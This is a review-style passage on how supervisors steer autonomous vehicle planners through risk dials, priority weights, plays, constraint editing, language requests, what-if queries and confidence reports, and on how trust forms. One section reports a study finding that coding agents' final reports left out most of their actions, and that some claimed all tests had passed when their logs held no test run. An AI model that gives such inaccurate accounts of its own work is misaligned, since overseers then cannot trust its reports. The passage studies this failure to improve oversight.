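A supervisor may find it easier to say when the vehicle has to arrive than how much risk it should take. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes route-planning software for military ground vehicles that has a control for each, plus a dial that balances travel time against the danger of detection by an enemy. The risk control finds the fastest route on which no map cell exceeds a stated risk, and the time control finds the safest route that takes no longer than a stated time. Soares and Grilo planned the same journey with each of the three controls on a map of a Portuguese army training area.

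| Control | Value | Distance | Time | Estimated chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | Safest | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |
| Dial | Fastest | 4.45 km | 19 min 44 s | 0.00% |
| Risk ceiling | 0.15 | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |
| Risk ceiling | 0.50 | 6.62 km | 24 min 3 s | 0.04% |
| Time limit | 30 min | 6.62 km | 29 min 59 s | 2.29% |
| Time limit | 40 min | 8.64 km | 39 min 59 s | 12.06% |

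The time limit gives the supervisor a clear choice, because allowing ten more minutes makes survival about five times as likely. The risk ceiling is easy to misread because it applies separately to each 25 m cell. With a ceiling of 0.50, the vehicle's estimated chance of surviving the whole route is 4 in 10,000, not the even chance a supervisor might expect. A ceiling of 0.15 produced the same route as the safest position of the dial, apparently because no direct route met the ceiling and the software used a fallback.

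The survival figures are probably too pessimistic to use as forecasts. The model treats every cell as a new, independent chance of detection, and it uses the highest risk found anywhere across a formation 300 m wide. The figures are still useful for comparing routes.

Even the time limit could be exceeded. When Soares and Grilo added new threats halfway along the route, the software repaired the plan, which lengthened the journey from 30 to 45 minutes and raised the estimated chance of survival from 1.5 to 5.3 per cent. A separate setting controls how far a repair may overrun, so the time limit alone does not fix the arrival time. No one has yet shown that commanders use these controls well. The software's trial in an army exercise checked only that a vehicle's control program could load the routes.

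### Choosing priorities

A team of vehicles usually has several objectives, and their relative importance can change during a mission. Some planners combine all the objectives into one fixed objective function. *ARENA* (2025), on planning for inspection drones, repeats the criticism that choosing this function becomes a "semi-blind" manual process when preferences change. One remedy is to let the supervisor change the weights in the function.

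Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested this with 30 students and researchers. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles (two drones, a boat and an armed aircraft) as they searched an area for ten hidden targets, tracked them, and destroyed hostile ones when the orders allowed it. The participant identified each target, approved every weapon launch and could create tasks such as searching part of the map. The vehicles divided the tasks by bidding for them, based on how much each task would improve the vehicle's plan. Participants could not assign a task to a particular vehicle. When the planner found a schedule at least 5 per cent better than the current one, a button flashed, and the participant could accept, reject or modify the new schedule.

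The study had three groups of ten participants. The first group worked with a fixed objective function. The second could select one priority at a time from a list of five: covering as much area as possible, carrying out the search tasks they had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel. The third could select any combination of the five. A selected priority had a weight of 1 and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would never schedule an attack without the operator's permission. Clare and colleagues offered only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, which would also affect a supervisor using a slider.

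Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement, which set priorities and defined when participants could destroy targets, stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the combination group had better awareness of the situation by most comparisons. It answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-priority group. It also scored higher than the fixed group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Both groups with adjustable priorities were better than the fixed group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. The combination group rated its own performance and confidence highest, but the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the planner's plans.

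The extra control didn't seem to increase the workload. The groups were busy for similar amounts of time, and at two points in the changing mission, the combination group answered messages faster than the fixed group.

Participants who could select only one priority changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 in the combination group. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders were to find new targets, the single-priority group found the most. But three of its members destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other two groups did. Clare and colleagues think the frequent switching probably made errors more likely. The priority setting can't be the whole explanation, because a person still had to approve each launch. The numbers are also small enough that, even if the type of control made no difference, all three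 violators would end up in the same group about one time in eleven.

Neither control let participants enter all of their orders. Halfway through the changing mission, they had to prioritize tracking targets closely, then saving fuel, then destroying hostile targets. The single-priority group could select only one of these at a time, and the combination group could select all three but not rank them. Clare and colleagues suggest testing a ranked list, or high, medium and low settings.

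Being able to change the priorities did not make the planner easy to understand. One participant in the combination group thought it made obviously poor decisions, and wrote: "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Others complained that vehicles sat idle while tasks went unassigned. Trust in the planner fell when a plan didn't seem logical, regardless of how good the plan was. Tricking the planner also makes the settings misleading to anyone else. If a supervisor selects "save fuel" only because it slows the vehicles down, a colleague who takes over will think fuel is short.

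### What the experiment leaves open

Clare and colleagues could not tell whether people had improved on what the automation could do alone or had only chosen better weights than the fixed formula used, in which case a better fixed formula might do just as well. They acknowledge that other priorities might have been better than the five they offered, which matched the measures they used to judge performance. All groups found more targets in the mission with changing orders, perhaps because the orders guided them well or because any reminder of the goals would have helped.

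The researchers also point out that comparing the groups in the changing mission is somewhat unfair, because the fixed objective could not be changed to suit new orders. This makes it more striking that the adjustable groups didn't perform significantly better overall. However, with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants learned the system in about 45 minutes, only one had any military experience, and the simulated sensors were always accurate.

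None of the five priorities concerned danger to the vehicles. The closest was saving fuel, which made the vehicles travel more slowly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can manage changing priorities under time pressure, but it provides little evidence of how well they would trade safety for speed.

### Whose tolerance for risk?

An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues describe, did include risk among the adjustable factors. Six participants could take up to 15 minutes to plan a mission for several drones before take-off. With some versions of the interface, they could change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

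Participants made the best plans, judged only by target value and time, with an interface that had no adjustable weights. Yet they gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control, found it more intuitive to adjust the weights, and trusted the resulting plans more. They confirmed to the researchers afterwards that they had decided for themselves how much risk to tolerate and had considered more than value and time.

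The adjustable weights may have led people to make worse plans that they felt better about. Or the participants may have noticed that the fastest way to the most valuable targets might lose an aircraft, and sensibly corrected for an omission in the instructions. Six people are too few to settle this. Either way, a high rating from users does not show that a control produces the plans an organisation wants. If the organisation has already decided how much risk is acceptable, adjustable weights let each supervisor replace that decision with their own, possibly without realising it.

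*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on ground robots with remote operators, in arrangements from direct steering to supervised autonomy. Experienced operators tend to predict more accurately how a robot will handle terrain. Novices often choose more conservative strategies, especially when they are uncertain or can't see well. Two operators can therefore make different decisions about the same ground with the same robot. Some reject ground that the robot rates as passable, while others override its warnings because they have crossed similar ground before.

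Feng and colleagues propose a score for how close a supervisor's risk limit is to the robot's. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the two limits to the width of the scale, with a minimum of 0. If the mine robot accepts ground with a risk rating of up to 0.6 and its supervisor would accept only 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 0.8. Feng and colleagues call the measure preliminary, but a designer could use it to find out whether several supervisors mean the same thing by "cautious".

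A novice and an expert might also choose different settings for reasons other than how much they value the robot. A novice who sets the slider to cautious because they don't know whether the robot can climb rubble may change their mind after watching it do so, but an expert who chose the same setting because the robot carries the only radio relay won't. The slider shows the same number in both cases, so a supervisor taking over at a change of shift also needs to know the reason for the setting. Otherwise, they may change it as soon as they see the robot avoid a slope they would have crossed.

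### Plays

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, base their Playbook on the way a coach can call a play by name and leave the players to work out the details. The supervisor and the automation share a model of the tasks, arranged in levels, and the supervisor can give instructions at any level.

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The user first chooses a play such as "Airfield Denial", which the software defines as flying in, attacking and flying out, and possibly suppressing air defences. The user has to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then tell the planner to finish the plan. A user who wants more control can open any part of the play and choose, for example, whether the aircraft fly in formation. A complete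 plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the planner can't produce a workable plan, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, it has to report this.

A play can include a risk posture. In the mine, a play called "quick look" might have the robot take the fastest passable route, cross loose rubble if necessary, stay in radio range and turn back when the battery reaches 40 per cent. The supervisor makes one selection, and the bolder posture ends with the play, whereas a slider stays where someone left it. But someone has to write the play in advance, and a supervisor who has forgotten what it includes might change more than they intended.

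Plays also help to decide what the vehicle should report. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people any work if they have to know everything it is doing and why, so what it tells them should depend on what they delegated. A supervisor who has called the "quick look" play needs to be told that the vehicle can't get back into radio range, but not that it went left around a boulder.

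*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) provides the main experimental support. It reports three experiments with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which participants supervised up to eight robots using plays, manual waypoints or both. The results gave initial support to a simple form of Playbook, but the experiments did not test plays that differed in how much risk they allowed.

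Clare and colleagues suspect that a fixed menu of plays is too limiting when events are hard to predict. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) object that an operator can modify each task in a play but has no systematic way to express preferences across a whole mission. Their alternative for search-and-rescue drones lets the operator sketch areas on a map, mark places to visit or avoid, set priorities for features such as trails, and build phrases like "Go north of the neighborhood". The software uses these inputs to estimate how valuable each part of the map is to the search.

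Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried this system on a realistic search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres. It matched their priorities at least as well as a method that learns preferences from examples, using about a tenth of the data and computing time. The experts rated it as easy to learn, although Ray and colleagues think operators would need structured training before using it on real searches. The system controls where a drone looks, not how much danger it accepts. A map would also suit a risk setting, though, because the supervisor in the mine may want the robot to accept more risk in one passage than in the next, which a single slider can't express.

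### Editing the limits directly

Supervisors can also work directly on the planner's constraints. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface of this kind for supervising a satellite that inspects another satellite. The interface comes from STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme. A neural network flies the inspecting satellite, and run-time assurance enforces the constraints. These include a minimum distance from the other satellite, a speed limit that falls as the two get closer, a minimum battery charge and a ban on pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun.

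On the settings screen, the operator can drag the constraints into order of priority, type in values, and switch constraints on or off. Each constraint has a help card with a diagram of what the numbers mean. Another screen shows a timeline of when the safety layer intervened and why.

The programme originally aimed to let operators change the weights on mission goals during flight. In simulation, the team trained a neural network on a range of weights so it could follow any the operator chose. This would give a learned planner the adjustable number it otherwise lacks. The network also used significantly less fuel than the comparison networks while still inspecting well. But the method wasn't mature enough for the interface, so the operator instead chooses between networks that engineers trained beforehand, such as one that saves fuel and one that is more aggressive.

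Limits in metres or degrees are precise, and the operator can check whether the satellite is keeping to them. Ranking the limits is harder than it looks, because the order matters only when two of them conflict. For example, the satellite might be able to charge its battery only by turning so that a sensor points at the Sun. An operator who ranked the battery first has accepted the risk to the sensor, perhaps without having thought of that situation. The switches are also a problem, because a limit that the operator can turn off is not a hard safety limit. A safer version of the screen would separate the limits that depend on the mission from those that nobody can change during flight.

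The published screens are mock-ups. Space Force personnel contributed to the design, but Hobbs and colleagues leave operator testing to future work, so they propose what the interface should offer without showing that it helps.

Some evidence from other robots suggests that people like to edit plans directly. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants felt significantly more in control when they could step through a robot's task plan and edit it than when they used a version that showed no plan. One participant found it much easier to enter a value for where an object should go than to describe the place in words. However, usability ratings did not differ between the versions, and feeling more in control does not necessarily lead to better results.

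### Settings in ordinary language

Large language models let a supervisor type or say "we're running late" and have software turn the request into numbers. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robotics judged recordings of drone missions but did not control the drones themselves. Those who compared language control with a conventional ground station preferred language control in three of the four types of task, though its delays weakened this preference on long, complicated tasks.

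Ordinary requests can be very ambiguous. *QuickLAP* (2025), on teaching semi-autonomous vehicles through spoken corrections, ranks its test phrases from "Be careful", the most ambiguous, to "Steer clear of the cone". A supervisor in a hurry is likely to say something closer to "Be careful".

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) gives a detailed example of how a request becomes a setting. A language model receives the request and a description of the traffic, then chooses a target speed and scores six weights from 1 to 10, including those for speed, smooth steering and avoiding collisions. The system divides each score by the average of all six, so raising one score slightly lowers the effect of the other five. It then multiplies each result by a hand-tuned value. Before anything changes, the user reads a plain-language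 description of the new behaviour and can correct it.

This step can reveal that the model has misunderstood the request, but it doesn't test what the car will do. After "I'm feeling dizzy", the description said the car would turn more gently and avoid sudden acceleration. In the simulated merge into traffic, the car's average acceleration was 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.22 after "you can drive normally", and it also steered slightly faster. These differences are small, and the surrounding traffic limited what the car could do, but they are the opposite of what the description said. The user would learn more from a preview of the planned path than from another sentence.

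In another simulation, the description of the scene stated that the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. The car had not yet merged, and it hit another vehicle. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain that the false statement led the planner not to prioritise collision risk. According to their published scores, the collision weight stayed at the engineers' hand-tuned value, while the weight on speed rose by 40 per cent and the penalty for hard acceleration fell by 40 per cent. Someone who checked only the collision weight would have found nothing wrong. The planner also had a very large penalty for paths with a high probability of collision, which the language model could not change, but it did not prevent the crash. These tests had no human participants, so they don't show how often a real user would notice such an error.

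A request can contain a preference, a claim about the world, or both, and a planner should treat the two differently. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) describes a simulated car that does this. A person can ask for more or less aggressive driving, while a separate safety check limits what the car does. If the person repeatedly misjudges how slippery the road is, the system corrects the estimate using data from earlier drives. The researchers report that the car stayed safe in both cases, but they measured safety as the share of time the car was less than 3 m out of position in its lane, a generous limit given that a typical lane is about 3.5 m wide.

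In the mine, the planner should act when the supervisor says "we're short of time", because only the supervisor knows that. The planner should not lower its estimate of a slope's danger just because the supervisor says "that slope is safe", since the robot's sensors can check that claim.

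## Asking the planner what it will do

A supervisor who cannot follow the planner's calculations can still ask about the results. The screen in the mine shows only where the robot plans to go. The software could answer at least five questions using the same map and planner.

| Question | How the software finds an answer | Why the answer may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What will you do next? | It displays the current plan | The planner may replace the plan within seconds |
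| What would you do at the other setting? | It plans again at that setting, without moving the vehicle | Later sensor readings may change the new plan too |
| Why this plan and not that one? | It scores both plans with the same formula and shows where the scores differ | The formula may leave out something important |
| How likely are you to succeed? | It simulates the plan many times and counts the results | The simulated ground may not behave like the real ground |
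| What would make you fail? | It lists the failures in the simulation and the assumptions behind the plan | The designers may not have noticed one of their assumptions |

An error in the map usually affects several of these answers at once, so the answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Plan previews and what-if queries

A preview shows the planned route, speeds and stops before the vehicle carries them out. The supervisor can check the plan against information the planner lacks, such as equipment a survey team left in the flat passage. The far end of the route is most likely to change, so a good preview would fade the route line with distance.

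A what-if query produces the same drawing for a setting that the vehicle isn't using. The software copies the current map, changes the risk setting in the copy, plans again and shows both routes side by side. Participants in Clare and colleagues' study could compare a proposed schedule with the current one in a similar way. At the fork in the mine, most movements of the slider don't change the route, and a what-if query would show the supervisor which ones do. The software could also plan at many settings in advance and mark the slider wherever the route changes. At the fork, the slider would have one mark, at about 0.575.

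Some planners are too slow to consult for most decisions during a mission. p-Sulu, for example, takes minutes to plan a flight.

A preview can also exaggerate the difference between two settings. At a cautious setting, it may show a cave robot making a long detour around distant ground, even though the robot would abandon the detour halfway once it had measured that ground better. To compare the settings fairly, the software has to simulate the whole journey at each one, including new sensor readings and replanning.

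### A worked comparison of two settings

In this invented example, the robot is at the fork with forty minutes of battery and two chambers to search. The supervisor asks how the current, cautious setting compares with the bold one. The software simulates the rest of the mission 1,000 times at each setting, using the same random slips and sensor errors for both so that neither gets easier conditions.

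| | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Flat passage | Loose rubble |
| Typical time to finish and return | 35 min | 24 min |
| Battery runs out on the way | 80 runs | 5 runs |
| Robot falls and can't get up | 0 runs | 30 runs |
| Probability of failure | 8% | 3.5% |
| Worst outcome | Stranded on level ground, where a crew can fetch it | On its back on a slope that nobody can safely climb |

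Suppose a crew needs two hours to fetch a stranded robot, and losing the robot is as bad as losing 100 hours of the crew's time. The average loss is then about 0.16 hours per mission at the cautious setting and 3 hours at the bold one. If the screen showed only the probability of failure, the supervisor would probably choose the bold setting, because it fails less than half as often.

The supervisor next asks what would happen at the cautious setting if the robot searched only the nearer chamber. That search would take 22 minutes and fail in 1 run out of 1,000. Most of the danger came from trying to search both chambers on one battery, which the supervisor could not have learned by moving the slider.

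If someone might be alive in the farther chamber, the bold setting could still be the right choice. The software cannot make that judgement, but the supervisor now knows that the bold setting carries about a 3 per cent chance of losing the robot.

A few simulated runs without a fall are weak evidence, just as a few real crossings are. If the true chance of a fall is 3 per cent, ten runs will contain no falls about 74 per cent of the time, so the screen should show the number of runs beside the result. More runs tend to produce rarer and worse accidents, so the worst outcome depends partly on how long the software ran. The average over the worst 5 per cent of runs is steadier.

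### Why this route and not that one

A supervisor who finds a plan illogical may have expected a different one. A contrastive explanation compares the planner's choice with that alternative.

The supervisor in the mine might draw a line across the rubble and ask why the robot isn't going that way. The software scores that route with the planner's objective function. Suppose the score is the travel time in minutes plus 10 times the accumulated danger, and a lower score is better.

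| | Time | Danger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat passage | 14 | 0.2 | 14 + 2 = 16 |
| Rubble | 5 | 1.5 | 5 + 15 = 20 |

Crossing the rubble saves 9 minutes but adds 13 points for danger. The software can also calculate the weight on danger at which the two scores are equal, which is about 6.9 (9 divided by 1.3). At any lower weight, the planner would cross the rubble.

A more detailed explanation would show the sources of the danger, for example that 1.2 of the 1.5 comes from one patch the sensors have barely covered. The supervisor could use this information, which the map's colours don't show, to decide whether to send the robot closer for a better look.

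If the supervisor's route breaks a constraint, the explanation should identify the constraint and how far the route exceeds it. The supervisor's route will sometimes score better than the planner's, because not every planner's search finds the best plan. The vehicle should then be able to use the supervisor's route.

The explanation can show that the planner chose correctly according to its scoring formula, but not that the formula is correct. With a learned cost map, it can show which patch of ground received a high penalty, but not always why.

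### How software estimates its own chance of success

A self-confidence report is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed at its task. In earlier work, experts had to assign confidence values in advance for the situations a vehicle might face. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), that computes these values automatically from the planner's information.

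FaMSeC covers five factors: whether the system has interpreted the task correctly, whether its model of the world matches reality, how good its planner is, how the plan is likely to turn out, and how the system did on similar tasks. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) suggests that the likely outcome and the planner's quality are the easiest to express as numbers.

Israelsen and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, measure a planner's quality by comparing its simulated results with those of a planner they trust. In one test, the trusted planner searched eight steps ahead, and the planners under assessment searched three steps or one. Running the trusted planner every time would cancel the time saved by using a faster one, so they use neural networks to predict the average and spread of the trusted planner's results. The comparison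 could help a supervisor whose vehicle has to replan in a hurry, because it shows when a more thorough search would probably have found a better plan.

The estimate of the likely outcome comes from simulation. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used a simulated robot that had to cross a grid containing obstacles, craters that ended the task, and debris that pushed it off course. The robot lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. The software simulated each crossing 100 times before the task began, then compared the points above a threshold of zero with the points below it. It converted the result into a score from −1 to 1 and then into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The published formula probably contains an error, because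 it cannot produce a negative score, yet participants saw the two lowest labels.

These labels are easy to misread because they depend on points, not only on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a successful crossing takes 30 moves and scores 70, while a failed one ends in a crater after 15 moves and scores −115. Gains and losses balance when the robot succeeds 62 per cent of the time. But the instructions described the middle label, "fair", as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations.

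Confidence also depends on the threshold. A robot that usually takes 35 minutes could have "very good" confidence for a 45-minute deadline and "bad" confidence for a 30-minute one, even though the robot and the ground are the same. A useful report would therefore state the threshold and the risk setting along with the confidence, for example "92 per cent likely to return within 40 minutes at the cautious setting".

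### When the estimate goes out of date

A rockfall can invalidate an estimate made at the start of the mission. Simulating the mission again every second would take a lot of computing, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-Triggered Robot Self-Assessment to Aid in Autonomy Adjustment*, use a quick check to decide when to run a new simulation.

The check compares the robot's actual position with the position the simulation predicted for that moment. It calculates the total probability of all positions less likely than the one observed. Suppose the simulation predicted that the robot would be 5 m along the passage, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The result is about 0.62 if the robot is at 4.5 m, and about 0.05 if it is at 3 m. With a threshold of 0.1, the software would run new simulations only in the second case, then report the updated confidence to the supervisor.

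Conlon and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with a 60-second limit on driving time. The robot met unexpected difficult ground after about 20 seconds and a wall across its path after about 40. Higher thresholds triggered more updates, which made the reported confidence more accurate but used more computing time. The quick check took an average of 0.003 seconds, compared with 46 seconds for only ten new simulations. The driving limit did not include computing time, but in the field the supervisor would have to stop the vehicle or rely on an old estimate for most of a minute while the simulations ran.

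The check also responded as expected on a real robot that encountered sandbags or a cardboard box. Only the paper's first author supervised the robot with the full system, so this work shows that the software can update its estimate but not that other supervisors would use the updates well.

A change of risk setting should also trigger a new estimate, because the vehicle may no longer follow the plan that the old estimate describes. The same applies to the automatic changes the cave robots make when they are trapped.

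### What would make the plan fail

The simulations used to estimate confidence can also show some of what the planner will do. In the mine, the software could replay the 80 runs in which the battery ran out and show that most of them involved a long wait for a better view of the ground. The supervisor would then know to watch for long waits.

This only works for failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulator treats rubble as solid, no simulated robot will fall because a stone moved. Another approach is to track the assumptions behind the robot's decisions. Cao, Gautam and colleagues describe such a method in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. It estimates the robot's probability of success before, during and after a task. For the robot in the mine, the assumptions might be that its position error is below half a metre, that its feet don't slip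 more than expected, and that the battery drains at the usual rate. A display could show which assumptions are starting to fail, giving the supervisor more information than a falling probability of success would.

The planner's estimate can be wrong. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment of whether the first prediction is correct. This could warn a supervisor not to rely on a confident report in unfamiliar conditions. The second assessment can also be wrong, so hard limits are still needed.

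### Whether better information leads to better reliance

The experiments support the claim that people rely on automation more appropriately when information helps them distinguish the plans they should accept from those they should reject, but not the broader claim that supervisors judge a plan better whenever they know more about it.

A pilot who knows that a decision aid is right 80 per cent of the time still can't tell from that figure when it is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

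The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is strong evidence for confidence reports, because both the pilots' beliefs and their actions improved.

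Conlon and colleagues' grid experiment gives a more mixed result. Its 155 participants, recruited online, could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Some saw reports the software computed, while others saw labels chosen at random. Every participant also did some tasks without a report. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well and others had one that made many random moves.

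Participants failed significantly less often with computed reports than without reports. They also abandoned more tasks, so successes didn't rise as much as failures fell. The analysis treats the tasks as independent, even though each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests.

Participants also drove more when the confidence label was "bad" or "very bad" and left more of the driving to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". They tended to do this whether or not the labels were accurate. They had little reason to doubt a label before the task began, and they were not told if it was accurate. A supervisor who follows an inaccurate confidence report is relying too much on it, even if that means taking control away from the robot.

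The labels also left out the probability of success, which participants needed to decide whether to abandon a task. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if they failed, 3 if they abandoned the task, and 0.1 for each manual move. Letting the robot drive the whole way was therefore better than giving up if its chance of success was above 40 per cent (the 2 points kept by abandoning, divided by the 5 kept by succeeding). A supervisor who sees only "Bad" can't tell whether the robot's chance is above or below that threshold.

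Participants' trust in the robot changed much less than their behaviour. On average, they rated its capability and reliability slightly higher with computed reports than with none, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25, respectively). A robot that drove well raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), by the same researchers, reports that self-assessments increased trust, improved performance and helped participants choose when to let the robot drive. The results for reliance are more consistent than those for trust.

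### Explaining the plan's reasons and predictions

Other experiments give people more than a confidence level. Many use the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed. It divides what a system can show into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's goals, current state and planned actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its predictions and their uncertainty. In the mine, the blue line belongs to level 1, the reason for avoiding the rubble to level 2, and the 8 per cent chance of failure to level 3.

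In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency with people who managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each level. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

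Performance improved as transparency increased, and neither workload nor response time rose, which is encouraging for designers who worry that explanations will slow people down. The experiment also suggests that showing the agent's reasons can help in a way that showing its confidence level cannot. If the agent's plan ignores an order from the commander, the agent may be highly confident and still be wrong, but a person who can see what it considered may notice that the order is missing.

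Trust also rose with transparency, but that doesn't show it became better calibrated. The agent was wrong equally often at every transparency level, so participants' trust could have moved closer to the agent's true reliability or overshot it. The improvement in performance is better evidence that the explanations helped.

In two related studies, *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that trust increased with transparency, but did not increase further when the display also showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that people seemed to find an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on important parts of it. A designer who chose the display people said they liked or trusted most might therefore remove the uncertainty information that was helping them.

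In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill studied explanations generated automatically from a simulated robot's decision-making. The explanations improved transparency, trust and the team's performance. Automatic generation matters for a vehicle with a risk setting because designers can't write an explanation in advance for every combination of terrain and setting.

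A system may lose little trust by admitting that it might fail. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a simulated grocery-collecting robot while tracking a moving ball with a mouse. On an 11-point scale, their trust averaged 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 7.0 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. The robot asked at random, though more often on harder tasks, so its requests were not a good guide to when it would fail. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence, but it gives designers little reason to hide a low confidence estimate to protect trust.

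### Reports that the system writes about itself

A supervisor who looks away for ten minutes will want a summary of what the vehicle did. If a language model writes that summary, the supervisor should be able to check it against a separate record.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports of coding agents, which use language models to write and run software, with logs of their actions in real developers' sessions. The average report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But when another language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, its average accuracy score was only 0.20 out of 1.

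The reports were also more likely to resemble the original plan when the agent had departed from it. A supervisor most needs an accurate report in these cases. In some examples, an agent reported that all tests had passed although the log contained no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not estimate how common false claims were, because the language model they used to check claims agreed with a human reader only 56 per cent of the time.

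Coding agents are very different from the planner in the mine, whose blue line comes directly from its calculations. They are more like a vehicle with an added language model that describes its plans in ordinary words. Longer descriptions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface for finding an agent's errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

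The route the mine robot took, the risk settings it used and the times when a safety layer intervened should come from the vehicle's log. If the summary states that the robot searched the second chamber, the supervisor should be able to select that sentence and see the sensor coverage on the map.

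## How trust in a planner forms, and where it goes wrong

Even with plan previews, confidence reports and a reliable log, a supervisor will judge the planner largely by watching the vehicle. The supervisor in the mine sees whether the robot arrives, moves as they expected, and picks the route they would have picked. They have probably heard stories about the robot from colleagues, and they know how serious a mistake would be. All of these influence trust, and any of them can mislead. For example, the robot may arrive by luck, or the supervisor's preferred route may be the wrong one.

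### Trust and self-confidence

In the founding experiments, people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could control part of the process by hand or leave it to automation. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, took over when they distrusted it, and watched it less the more they trusted it.

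If supervisors of robots react the same way, they could trust the robot in the mine less after an odd pause, even if the route it then takes is good. The size of an error also matters. *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites early research on plant operators in which trust grew with familiarity and fell more after larger faults.

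Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own skill, and manual control when the reverse was true. A supervisor may therefore take over from a planner they consider good because they think they can do better. If the supervisor in the mine overrates their ability to steer a legged robot from a laptop, they will take over too often even if they know exactly how reliable the planner is.

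### False alarms and missed dangers

A robot can raise a false alarm, such as stopping for a shadow, or miss a danger, such as a hole it walks into. Dixon and Wickens compared these errors in 2006, in experiments where people flew a simulated drone with an imperfect aid that warned of system failures. When the aid was prone to false alarms, people handled the failures less well. When it was prone to misses, they did worse on their other tasks, presumably because they were checking the gauges. In a further experiment with McCarley, published in 2007, false alarms did more harm overall, making people less ready to act on an alarm and less willing to leave the aid unwatched.

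Petersen and colleagues also found that false alarms reduced trust in a driving simulator. The car kept its lane and speed and warned of stopped vehicles ahead, but the driver had to steer around any that blocked the lane. Meanwhile, drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. In preliminary results from 27 drivers, trust was lower when 30 per cent of the warnings were false. Fog that halved how far the drivers could see made little difference, so trust seems to have depended more on the car's errors than on the danger of the road.

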